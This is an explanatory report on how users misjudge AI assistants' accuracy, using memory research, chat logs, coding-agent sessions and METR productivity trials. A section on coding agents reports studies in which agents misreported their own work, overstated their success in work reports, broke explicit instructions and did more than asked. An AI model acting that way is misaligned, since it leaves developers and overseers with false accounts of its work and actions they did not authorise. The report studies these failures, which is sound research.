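People did worst when both they and the chatbot had contributed to the work. When they had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. They were nearly as confident when they were wrong about these ideas as when they were right, differing by less than one point.

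Part of this result may come from reasoning rather than memory. During the test, people saw the sentences but not the original ideas. Someone who had forgotten where an idea came from could reasonably assume that whoever wrote the sentence had also thought of the idea. That assumption is correct only when both came from the same source, which matches the pattern in the table.

The researchers' model of memory supports the same conclusion. They used it to estimate that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest, choosing AI in 43% of their guesses. At those rates, they would have been right about 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or 65%, of the chatbot's ideas. Forgetting and guessing at these average rates can't produce a figure as low as 38%, so something about the mixed work must have misled people, probably their own sentence.

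Participants also wrongly claimed to have worked on 39% of the new sentences about familiar problems and 18% of those about unfamiliar ones. At the end, they overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Participants who thought they had done well on the ideas had not reliably done better than the rest (a correlation of 0.13, which could be due to chance). People also misjudge other aspects of their AI use, including its benefits on simple tasks, according to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026).

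The study tested whether people remembered where an idea came from, not whether it was any good. Memory for source matters here because a user who forgets the source can blame the wrong party for an error. Suppose the analyst discovers next month that the discharge dates are wrong. If the assistant chose the column but she wrote the paragraph describing it, she may think that she chose the column, and her opinion of the assistant won't change. Zindulka and colleagues raise this possibility. A user might also blame the assistant for her own bad idea, since people attributed 36% of their own ideas to AI when the chatbot had helped with the sentence.

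Participants spent about 75 minutes producing the material, so the experiment resembled a working session more than most do. But their 40 ideas were separate, they didn't know that a memory test would follow, and they had no chat history to consult. The analyst can scroll back through hers if she thinks to. Users may also retain some knowledge after they forget the details. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) suggest that people who have forgotten which website a statement came from may still recall whether it was a chatbot or a site written by humans.

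### Striking moments and endings

According to the peak–end rule, from research by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. By this rule, the analyst would judge her week largely by the afternoon she lost to the faulty join and by Friday's last request. But the rule describes how pleasant or painful an experience seems in retrospect, and nobody seems to have tested whether it also applies to estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy.

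The closest evidence about chatbots is a hypothesis from *Tartan* (2018), which describes a chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Some of the chatbot's conversations ended abruptly, while others ended with scripted pleasantries. The builders suggested that a positive ending left users with a better impression of the whole conversation. Users were rating the conversation, though, and a pleasant goodbye has no bearing on whether the earlier answers were right.

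In one experiment with robots, a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than an earlier failure did, but in another, severe errors at the start did more harm. So there is no good reason to assume that the last answer of a session always counts most. If it does count heavily, users could overestimate or underestimate the assistant's accuracy, because people often stop when they have what they want or when they give up.

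### Streaks

Pattern-seeking means inferring a rule about when or why the assistant is right from outcomes that may be due to chance. Suppose an analyst gets three wrong answers in a row on Thursday afternoon. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that any three particular answers are all wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The analyst may conclude that something has changed.

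But she would have been just as struck by three errors in a row on Monday. The relevant figure is the chance of such a run somewhere in the 100 answers. Let Q(n) be the chance that no run of three errors has occurred in the first n answers. For the first run to be complete at answer n, there must be no run in the first n − 4 answers, then one right answer, then three wrong ones. The right answer and the three wrong ones have a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064, so:

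Q(n) = Q(n − 1) − 0.0064 × Q(n − 4)

Q is 1 for up to two answers and 0.992 for three. Continuing the calculation to 100 answers gives Q(100) = 0.53, so the chance of at least one run of three errors is about 47%. Over an afternoon of 40 answers, that chance is 22%. The same assistant has about a 93% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row at some point in 100, which could persuade the analyst that she no longer needs to check.

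A streak is much better evidence when the user predicts it. If the analyst already suspects that the assistant mishandles dates, and its next three answers about dates are all wrong, the 0.8% figure applies and the errors strongly support her suspicion. If she only notices after three errors that they all involved dates, the pattern is weaker evidence, because she could have found a common feature in almost any three requests.

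Errors in real sessions often aren't independent, because one mistake, such as the faulty join, can spoil later answers. Runs of errors are therefore probably more common than the calculation suggests, and some have a cause that a user can fix by starting a new conversation. The 47% means only that a run of three is, by itself, weak evidence of a change, whether she blames the time of day or suspects the company has altered the model.

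Psychologists have long known that people see patterns in random sequences. Biswas and colleagues mention "seeing patterns in noise" as one way in which people overreact to evidence, yet participants in their experiment changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy too little. The same person might hardly change her estimate after three errors but still become convinced that the assistant is less accurate on Thursdays. The experiment measured only the estimates, so it can't show whether participants saw such patterns.

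### Prompt rituals

A user may also credit her own wording for a good answer. Suppose the analyst adds "think carefully" to 30 of 40 requests. The assistant gets 24 of those 30 right, and 8 of the 10 without the phrase. Its accuracy is 80% either way, but she has seen the phrase followed by a right answer 24 times, more often than any other combination. Seeing a connection between unrelated things is called an illusory correlation. Studies in general psychology have found that people give too much weight to cases in which two things occur together, and too little to how those cases compare with the rest.

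Rituals can also begin with a failure. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, notes that the same prompt can produce different responses. Suppose the assistant gets a kind of request right half the time, however the analyst phrases it. After a failure, she adds "think carefully" and tries again up to three times. She has an 87.5% chance of getting a right answer, and she will probably remember the phrase as what fixed the problem.

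She could still be right that wording matters. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model often fails at a task and then succeeds when the user rephrases the request slightly. Even an odd phrase might have an effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tests whether irrelevant instructions can steer a model by having a second model write strange prompts that are unrelated to mathematics but might make the first answer school maths problems in a more disciplined way. A user who believes in a peculiar phrase therefore isn't necessarily superstitious, but she can't tell from her experience whether it works.

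One student interviewed by Viana and colleagues asked for a recipe using only the ingredients at home, and three times in a row the model suggested buying more. The student learned to write more specific prompts and was sometimes rude. The more specific prompts probably helped, but someone who changes the instructions and the tone together can't tell which change worked. The student also liked to thank the AI, knowing that this made no difference to the answers. Counting such habits as superstitions would overstate how many users hold false beliefs.

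Testing whether a phrase improves accuracy takes far more data than one person collects. If "think carefully" raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, the analyst would need about 900 checked answers with the phrase and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Researchers have noticed the problem but haven't measured it closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people who aren't AI experts try and fail to design prompts. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) remarks that people judge what AI can do from limited interactions, and that their inferences "can often be superstitious". No one seems to have tested this directly by running the same requests with and without the phrases users are convinced work, and asking those users to predict the difference.

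### From one answer to other tasks

The patterns users look for depend partly on how they think the assistant works. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls these informal explanations folk theories and notes that experts hold them too. Users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) described ChatGPT as magic, a "super searcher" or a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings likely words together. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a super searcher might blame an error on a bad web page and expect few errors on well-documented subjects.

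Folk theories also affect what users count as a failure. In conversations analysed for *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), some people referred to earlier chats that the model couldn't see. One asked it to redo "the previous programming problem you solved". A user who expects the assistant to remember yesterday's correction may see a repeated mistake as evidence that it can't learn, when it simply had no access to the correction.

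Many users seem to reason about AI as they would about a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The study concerned choices, not factual accuracy, but the same habit could mislead users about what an assistant can do. A language model that can explain a statistical method may still be unable to add up a column of figures reliably, which a colleague who could explain the method could usually do.

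Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested such inferences directly. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. When the two questions were paired at random, participants usually didn't change their estimate. This suggests that users don't take one success as proof of ability at everything.

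When people did generalise, they did so fairly predictably. The researchers trained a small language model that took the questions as input to predict whether an estimate would change, and it reached an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the observed answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.69 when it also used whether both questions came from the same kind of task. So the subject matter influenced people more than whether the answer was right.

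Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. For random pairs of questions, the model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high, since Vafa and colleagues deliberately collected extra examples in which people were likely to change their minds. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, since Bayes' rule also gives errors more weight when expectations are high.

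Sensible generalisations about a model's accuracy can still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

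Vafa and colleagues also estimated what would happen if people used a model only where they expected it to succeed. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the model's results. When wrong answers and missed opportunities mattered equally, GPT-4 scored best (0.569, compared with 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca). When people had to be 99% sure before using a model, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca).

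The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the ranking of models they base this on is weak evidence. The gap in scores is about one point, the estimate uses 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, and a trained model simulated people's judgments. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and so would have been badly overconfident about the weak model's failures as well as the strong one's.

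Participants revised their estimate after seeing only one answer, while the analyst has seen a hundred. But more experience may not correct her expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

Users can learn where a tool fails if its failures are regular enough. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language. They propose experiments that vary how easy an AI's error patterns are to learn. The analyst could easily learn a useful rule such as "it misreads identifiers that begin with a zero", but she would first have to notice the missing patients.

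## Which errors users contest in recorded conversations

Interaction logs don't depend on anyone's memory. Suppose the hospital analyst objected to two of the forty answers she received. One gave her a table when she had asked for a chart, and the other included a formula that returned an error message. She wrote nothing about the faulty join, which is an invisible failure, and the log doesn't show whether she noticed it. Studies of thousands of conversations have the same problem.

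### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million. Participants used ChatGPT for free between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. Potts and Sudhof started with the 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything that WildChat's labels marked as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, and sampled at random from the rest.

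Language models then labelled the sample in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each checked the conversations turn by turn for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the AI, such as a factual error or false confidence, and 13 concerned the user, such as correcting the AI or expressing frustration. Opus was then given a short report of the signals, without the conversation itself, and judged whether something had gone wrong. It labelled a failure visible if the user had reacted to it and invisible if not. If the user had reacted to only some of the failures, it labelled the conversation mixed.

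To test the method, the researchers had Opus and GPT-5.4 both carry out the second stage on 10,000 conversations. The models' agreement was 94%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The 94% averages four yes-or-no decisions about each conversation, one for each possible label, and a disagreement about one conversation affects only two of the four. The figures for the separate labels imply that the models labelled about 12% of conversations differently. When the models read the conversations instead of the reports, they differed on about 28%.

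High agreement doesn't show that the labels were right. Both models worked from the same reports, so a mistake in the first stage could affect both models' labels. The first stage was also much less consistent, with a kappa of only 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations while developing the categories, but they had no ground truth for the 100,000.

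The models detected failures in 62,557 conversations (63%). Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, so a company that looked only for complaints would miss most failures. Failures included answers that missed the user's goal or completed only part of the task, so 63% is not the rate of factual errors.

The 79% also depends heavily on how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, and a failure in such a conversation is almost bound to be invisible because the user never wrote again to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. If we count every failure in a one-message conversation as invisible, these percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the invisible failures came from one-message conversations. A smaller sample in the same paper, in which 41.7% of one-message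 conversations failed, implies a little over half. For long sessions, 50% is the more relevant figure, though some of the conversations behind it had only two user messages.

### The confidence trap

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types. The most common was the walkaway, in which the user stops writing before the assistant has resolved the request. The silent mismatch, in which the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, was also very common.

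In the confidence trap, the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge. For example, the assistant might wrongly tell an analyst that patients on ward 6 stay exactly 5.1 days, citing the discharge column, and she might thank it and ask about ward 7. The false answers often included precise details and real-sounding sources. Similar cues made single answers more credible in experiments. The trap was most closely associated with subjects that involve factual knowledge, while visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it fail.

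The instructions for labelling a "confidence trap" described a user who "walks away with wrong information", but the log showed only that nobody had objected. The models' agreement on this label was very high in the second stage (kappa 0.92), but they had agreed far less in the first stage about whether an answer showed false confidence (kappa 0.46).

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers also tested newer models. They took 2,000 one-message conversations, had two GPT models (4.1 and 5.4) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) answer the same requests, and labelled the new answers the same way. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. This is good evidence of improvement, although some of the answers Opus labelled were its own.

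Potts and Sudhof also found that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. But the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers, so they couldn't object to them. Although the test shows that newer models make fewer mistakes on these requests, it can't show whether today's users notice a larger or smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

### Skilled users have more failures on record

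In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined how failures vary with users' skill. They sampled 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 in a larger version of WildChat. They then removed two groups of near-identical conversations that distorted the sample, one based on a viral template for writing image prompts and the other from a chatbot in a gaming group. This left 20,969 conversations.

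Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency, or skill in working with AI, as minimal, low, moderate or high. Users earned high ratings by refining their requests and questioning the output, and low ratings by accepting whatever the AI produced. The model also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled failures with their earlier two-stage method.

Failures appeared in 64% of conversations with highly fluent users and 24% of those with minimally fluent users. But 59% of the highly fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the minimally fluent users'. The researchers call this the paradox of AI fluency. Highly fluent users also had fewer invisible failures in absolute terms. In every 100 conversations, they had about 38 with visible failures, 12 with mixed failures and 14 with invisible ones, while minimally fluent users had about three with visible failures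 and 21 with invisible ones.

Highly fluent users also attempted harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 compared with 1.5. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, conversation length and the number of skilled behaviours, higher fluency still predicted both more success and more visible failures. Harder tasks made failures less visible, so difficulty alone can't explain why highly fluent users objected so often.

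How the researchers measured fluency may explain part of the result. The fluency ratings and the failure labels came from the same conversations, and objecting to an answer counted toward a higher rating. Someone who spots a mistake, closes the window and fixes it by hand would look passive, and the conversation would count as an invisible failure. The ratings also describe conversations rather than people, so the study doesn't show that anyone gets better at noticing errors with practice.

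Highly fluent users objected to something in about half of their conversations, and minimally fluent users in three or four out of 100. That is about a fourteenfold difference, although failures were less than three times as common among the highly fluent. If complaints are a rough guide to what people noticed, two people could form very different opinions of the same assistant because one gives it harder work and contests more of the results.

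### Less questioning of finished work

Users question an assistant less when it produces something that looks finished. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January, each with several exchanges. The company regards 24 behaviours as signs of skilled use, but only 11 of them can be seen in a conversation. It used a language model to check each conversation for those 11.

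In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or another finished item, which Anthropic calls an artifact. Compared with people in other conversations, people in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

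Users may have questioned the assistant less because polished outputs made checking seem unnecessary. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that people may have tested the results outside the conversation. People can test a program by running it, but they often have to ask for more to understand an explanation. The drop in questioning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less overall.

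People who kept refining their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Anthropic recommends continuing the conversation for this reason. However, the study doesn't show that refining work makes people more critical, and a longer conversation also gives them more opportunities to question Claude's reasoning.

### What programmers object to

Logs from coding agents come closer to a long working session, because they often include many requests on one project and record every file edited and command run. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer contested something the agent had done, and a second pass to discard those without enough evidence. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a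 sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. The table shows what developers objected to in a code editor and on the command line, where agents tend to work alone for longer. An episode can count in more than one row.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
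| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Developers complain most often about errors they can recognise without testing anything. They know what they asked for, so they can often tell at once when an agent ignores an instruction. They may discover faulty code only by running it, and if the fault is small, they may fix it without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues warn that their data misses such fixes more often than it misses complaints about broken instructions. The table therefore shows which errors developers contest, but not which errors agents make most often.

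The pattern also appears outside programming. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a list of key phrases to find corrections in 16,000 agent sessions, half of them from the researchers' own assistant. Users explicitly corrected the agent in 38.7% of sessions with several user messages and 2.0% of those with one. About 7,000 corrections concerned lost context, such as forgetting something the user had mentioned earlier, and only 316 concerned invented information. Agents may seldom invent things, or users may seldom catch them. A list of phrases may also detect "I already told you" more easily than a polite question about a suspicious number.

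To tell how many errors go unchallenged, researchers need to count errors whether or not anyone complained about them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports by coding agents against the logs. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the evidence or went beyond it. Some of these claims may have been true, since the count included claims for which the agent lacked adequate support.

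In a separate analysis of claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent said its fix would create missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then found that its code was discarding every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The user could contest the claim because restarting the server clearly showed that the fix had failed.

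Contesting an error also takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and nearly 13 more minutes of agent time. A developer who notices a small mistake may reasonably correct it herself.

Complaints are not always evidence of failure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted or pushed back on about half of their turns. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of sessions in the collection at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering, with developers asking for something different after seeing a draft.

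### Approving and interrupting agents

Coding agents can require permission before they act, so their logs also record what users approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

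Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Beginners can reject an action when the agent asks for permission, so they have less to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who distrust it have less reason to keep using it.

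Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as providing missing technical context or corrections, 17% as reactions to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Approval is even weaker evidence of what users believe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. They may do so out of habit or because most requests are safe. A developer may also approve an action she has doubts about because she can easily undo it.

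### What silence can show

Suppose two analysts use the same assistant and each leaves 80% of its errors unchallenged. The first notices 40% of the errors and mentions half of those. The second notices 80% but mentions only a quarter of those, because she prefers to fix things herself. Their logs would contain the same number of complaints. But the first analyst had noticed only a quarter of the errors she didn't mention, while the second had noticed three quarters of them. If n is the share of errors a user notices and s is the share of noticed errors she mentions, then:

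share of unmentioned errors that she had noticed = n(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ns)

We can use a log to estimate the share of errors that users contest if someone has independently identified the errors. But we can't tell from the log whether users who stayed silent missed an error or noticed it and said nothing, so findings that users were silent about 79% or 50% of failures don't tell us how many people were fooled.

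Some users reject what the assistant gives them without saying so. In the sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues, only 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions that developers saved to their projects. The developers chose not to keep most of the rest, perhaps because they thought it was wrong, changed their plans or needed it only for a test. Someone who read only the conversation could mistake this discarded code for code the developer had accepted.

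Other users leave because they have noticed a problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and looks separately at those that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Some may have concluded that the agent couldn't do the job, while others may have been unable to explain what they needed.

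*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, found that open frustration was among the strongest predictors that a student would not continue. One student objected to an answer because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. This feedback came from outside the conversation, and the researchers know about it only because the student mentioned it.

Users may also notice a flaw and not mind. One person who asked a browser agent for six tuna recipes noticed that there were only five but decided that was probably enough, and so would have left no complaint.

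Dissatisfied users who keep writing often don't make their dissatisfaction obvious. There is also little direct evidence on whether ratings from the buttons under each answer track correctness. The closest evidence comes from people who labelled their own conversations. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether models could detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. One person asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, marked the answer as dissatisfying and replied only "SHORTER".

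About 17.8% of the messages followed a dissatisfying answer. Each method's score was the share of the messages it flagged that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over every possible cut-off, so random guessing would score 17.8%. The best method that used only the user's message scored 33.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The dataset was small, and better methods might find more. But if these messages are typical, many answers that users were unhappy with don't appear as visible failures in a log. Users can also be dissatisfied with an answer without thinking it's wrong, since a profile can be accurate but too long.

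What a user does next can narrow the possibilities. If the analyst pastes the average of 5.1 days into a request for a summary, she is relying on it, although she may still doubt it. If she rewords the question and asks for the average again, she probably isn't satisfied with the first answer. If she moves on to ward 7, she may believe the figure, but she may also have checked it against last year's return, decided that a rough number would do, or not read it at all.

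## How to check users' reports against interaction logs

To check a user's overall judgement, a researcher can ask her for it and then score the assistant's answers in her log. Suppose the hospital analyst has used the assistant for three months and says that it is "right nine times in ten". The researcher can draw a random sample from the 1,200 answers in her chat history and ask people who don't know her estimate to score it. Checking every answer would take weeks, and checking only the ones she remembers would bias the result, because her recall is selective.

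### Turning the claim into a number

Before opening the log, the researcher has to find out what the analyst is counting when she says the assistant is "right nine times in ten." Suppose the assistant's answers are right 70% of the time, and she asks once more whenever one is wrong. If the second attempt is also right 70% of the time, she gets a correct result in 91% of her tasks, so her estimate is accurate for tasks but too high for individual answers. With a coding assistant, she might be counting suggested edits instead. The researcher also needs to decide in advance how to score answers whose only fault is that they build on an earlier mistake, such as the faulty join.

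Users' reports can look wrong when the survey and the logs count different things. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 people and collected their ChatGPT histories. In the survey, 71% said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, but the most common topic in the histories was health, at 10.1%. These results don't conflict, because the survey counted how many people used ChatGPT for a given purpose, while the histories showed how often each topic came up.

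The wording of a question can also change the answer. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on which of three questions METR asked. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher, since people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But two of the questions about value should have given nearly the same result, and their answers differed noticeably. A researcher who checked a claim about speed against a measure of value could therefore find an overestimate only because the two measure different things.

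The claim and the log must also cover the same period. If the company replaced the model in April, the analyst may be describing the new one, while half of her log comes from the old one.

Finally, she should commit to a number before she sees any of the log. Once she has read three mistakes, she can't reliably report what she thought beforehand. It also helps if she gives a range, because "nine times in ten" may be rounded from anything between 85% and 95%. If she also rates individual answers before learning whether they are right, the researcher can measure her calibration and discrimination as well as her bias.

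### Sampling and scoring the answers

Suppose a user claims that 90% of the answers the assistant gave her from March to May were correct. To check this, the researcher numbers all 1,200 answers from that period and draws 60 at random. Sampling only the conversations in which she complained would make the assistant look worse than it was, and letting her choose typical examples would make the check depend on her memory again.

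Two labellers then score each answer as correct or incorrect. They see the request, the conversation up to that point and the hospital's files, but not her claim, because it might influence them in doubtful cases. The researcher should also hide her next message. If she replied "great, thanks" to a wrong average and the labellers took that as a sign of success, their score would partly reflect the belief it is meant to check.

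The labellers pass 45 of the 60 answers, or 75%. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The analyst's estimate of 90% lies above this range, so she probably overestimates the assistant's accuracy. The best estimate of her bias is 15 points, but 6 to 27 points is plausible. To estimate the accuracy to within 5 points, the researcher would need about 290 answers.

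Labellers also make mistakes. Suppose that they pass 95% of correct answers and catch 80% of wrong ones. Some of the 45 answers they passed are then probably wrong, and a few that they failed may be right. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use this correction:

corrected accuracy = (share passed + catch rate − 1) ÷ (pass rate + catch rate − 1)

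The pass rate is the share of correct answers that labellers pass, and the catch rate is the share of wrong answers they mark as wrong. The result is (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.55 ÷ 0.75, or about 73%. The correction also widens the interval to 57%–86%, which still excludes 90%.

This assumes that the researcher knows the labellers' error rates exactly. In practice, she would estimate them by mixing in answers she already knows to be right or wrong. If the labellers caught 16 of 20 known errors, their true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%, and the corrected accuracy would range from 62% to 77% before allowing for chance in the sample of 60. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own errors, in which case both the real catch rate and the assistant's accuracy are lower than estimated.

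The interval also assumes that the answers are independent, which is roughly true of 60 answers scattered over three months. But labellers need context to judge an answer, so a researcher might save effort by scoring ten answers from each of six sessions. Answers from the same session may be correlated, for example if one early mistake leads to more. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 answers are only as informative as about 21 independent ones, and the interval for the uncorrected 75% widens to between 54% and 88%. The research group Epoch AI treated each contributor's day as an independent observation when it used logs to estimate the human effort behind AI-assisted code. If the same contributors appear on many days, intervals calculated this way are probably too narrow.

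### Beliefs about speed

Most published comparisons of users' beliefs with records concern something other than accuracy, and the best-known one concerns speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. The tasks averaged two hours each and came from large software projects to which the developers had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

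Before each coin flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

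The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 24% based on the working times they reported and 25% based on the length of screen recordings. Their forecasts also correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, which they never observed. No log contains this information either, which is why the researchers needed the coin flip. Accuracy is easier to check, because a labeller can score an answer without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

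Developers in the trial evidently noticed many of the AI's faults. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes it generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. The trial therefore doesn't show that they overestimated how often the AI was right, even though they still thought it had saved them time. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although others noticed no difference in effort.

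In an earlier trial, users instead underestimated how much AI sped up their work. Freelance developers wrote a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Lobentanzer attributes the difference in measured effects to the tasks, because a small standard program suits an AI tool better than a mature project full of unwritten conventions.

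The developers' estimates in the two trials differed by 15 points, while the measured effects differed by 75, so we can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. People may report a moderate gain whatever the actual effect, but two trials with different tools and participants can't establish that.

Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their consultations. Most of them (86.5%) thought they were spending less time on documentation. Heavier use was associated with slightly less documentation time, about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of visits with AI. But the physicians who thought they had saved time were no more likely to have saved any than the others. A group can therefore be right about the direction of a change even when each member's belief tells us almost nothing about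 whether that member's own time changed.

### Later results from METR

The slowdown result applies to tools from early 2025, not necessarily to current ones. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower), so neither result excludes a small slowdown.

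METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial had lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks that didn't allow AI.

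It had also become harder for developers to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. Self-reported times closely matched the screen recordings in the first trial, but they may be less reliable for people who run agents. METR's account of the second trial doesn't include the developers' average estimate of their gains, so we don't know whether they still overestimated them. A belief that was wrong in early 2025 could have become correct a year later just because the tools improved.

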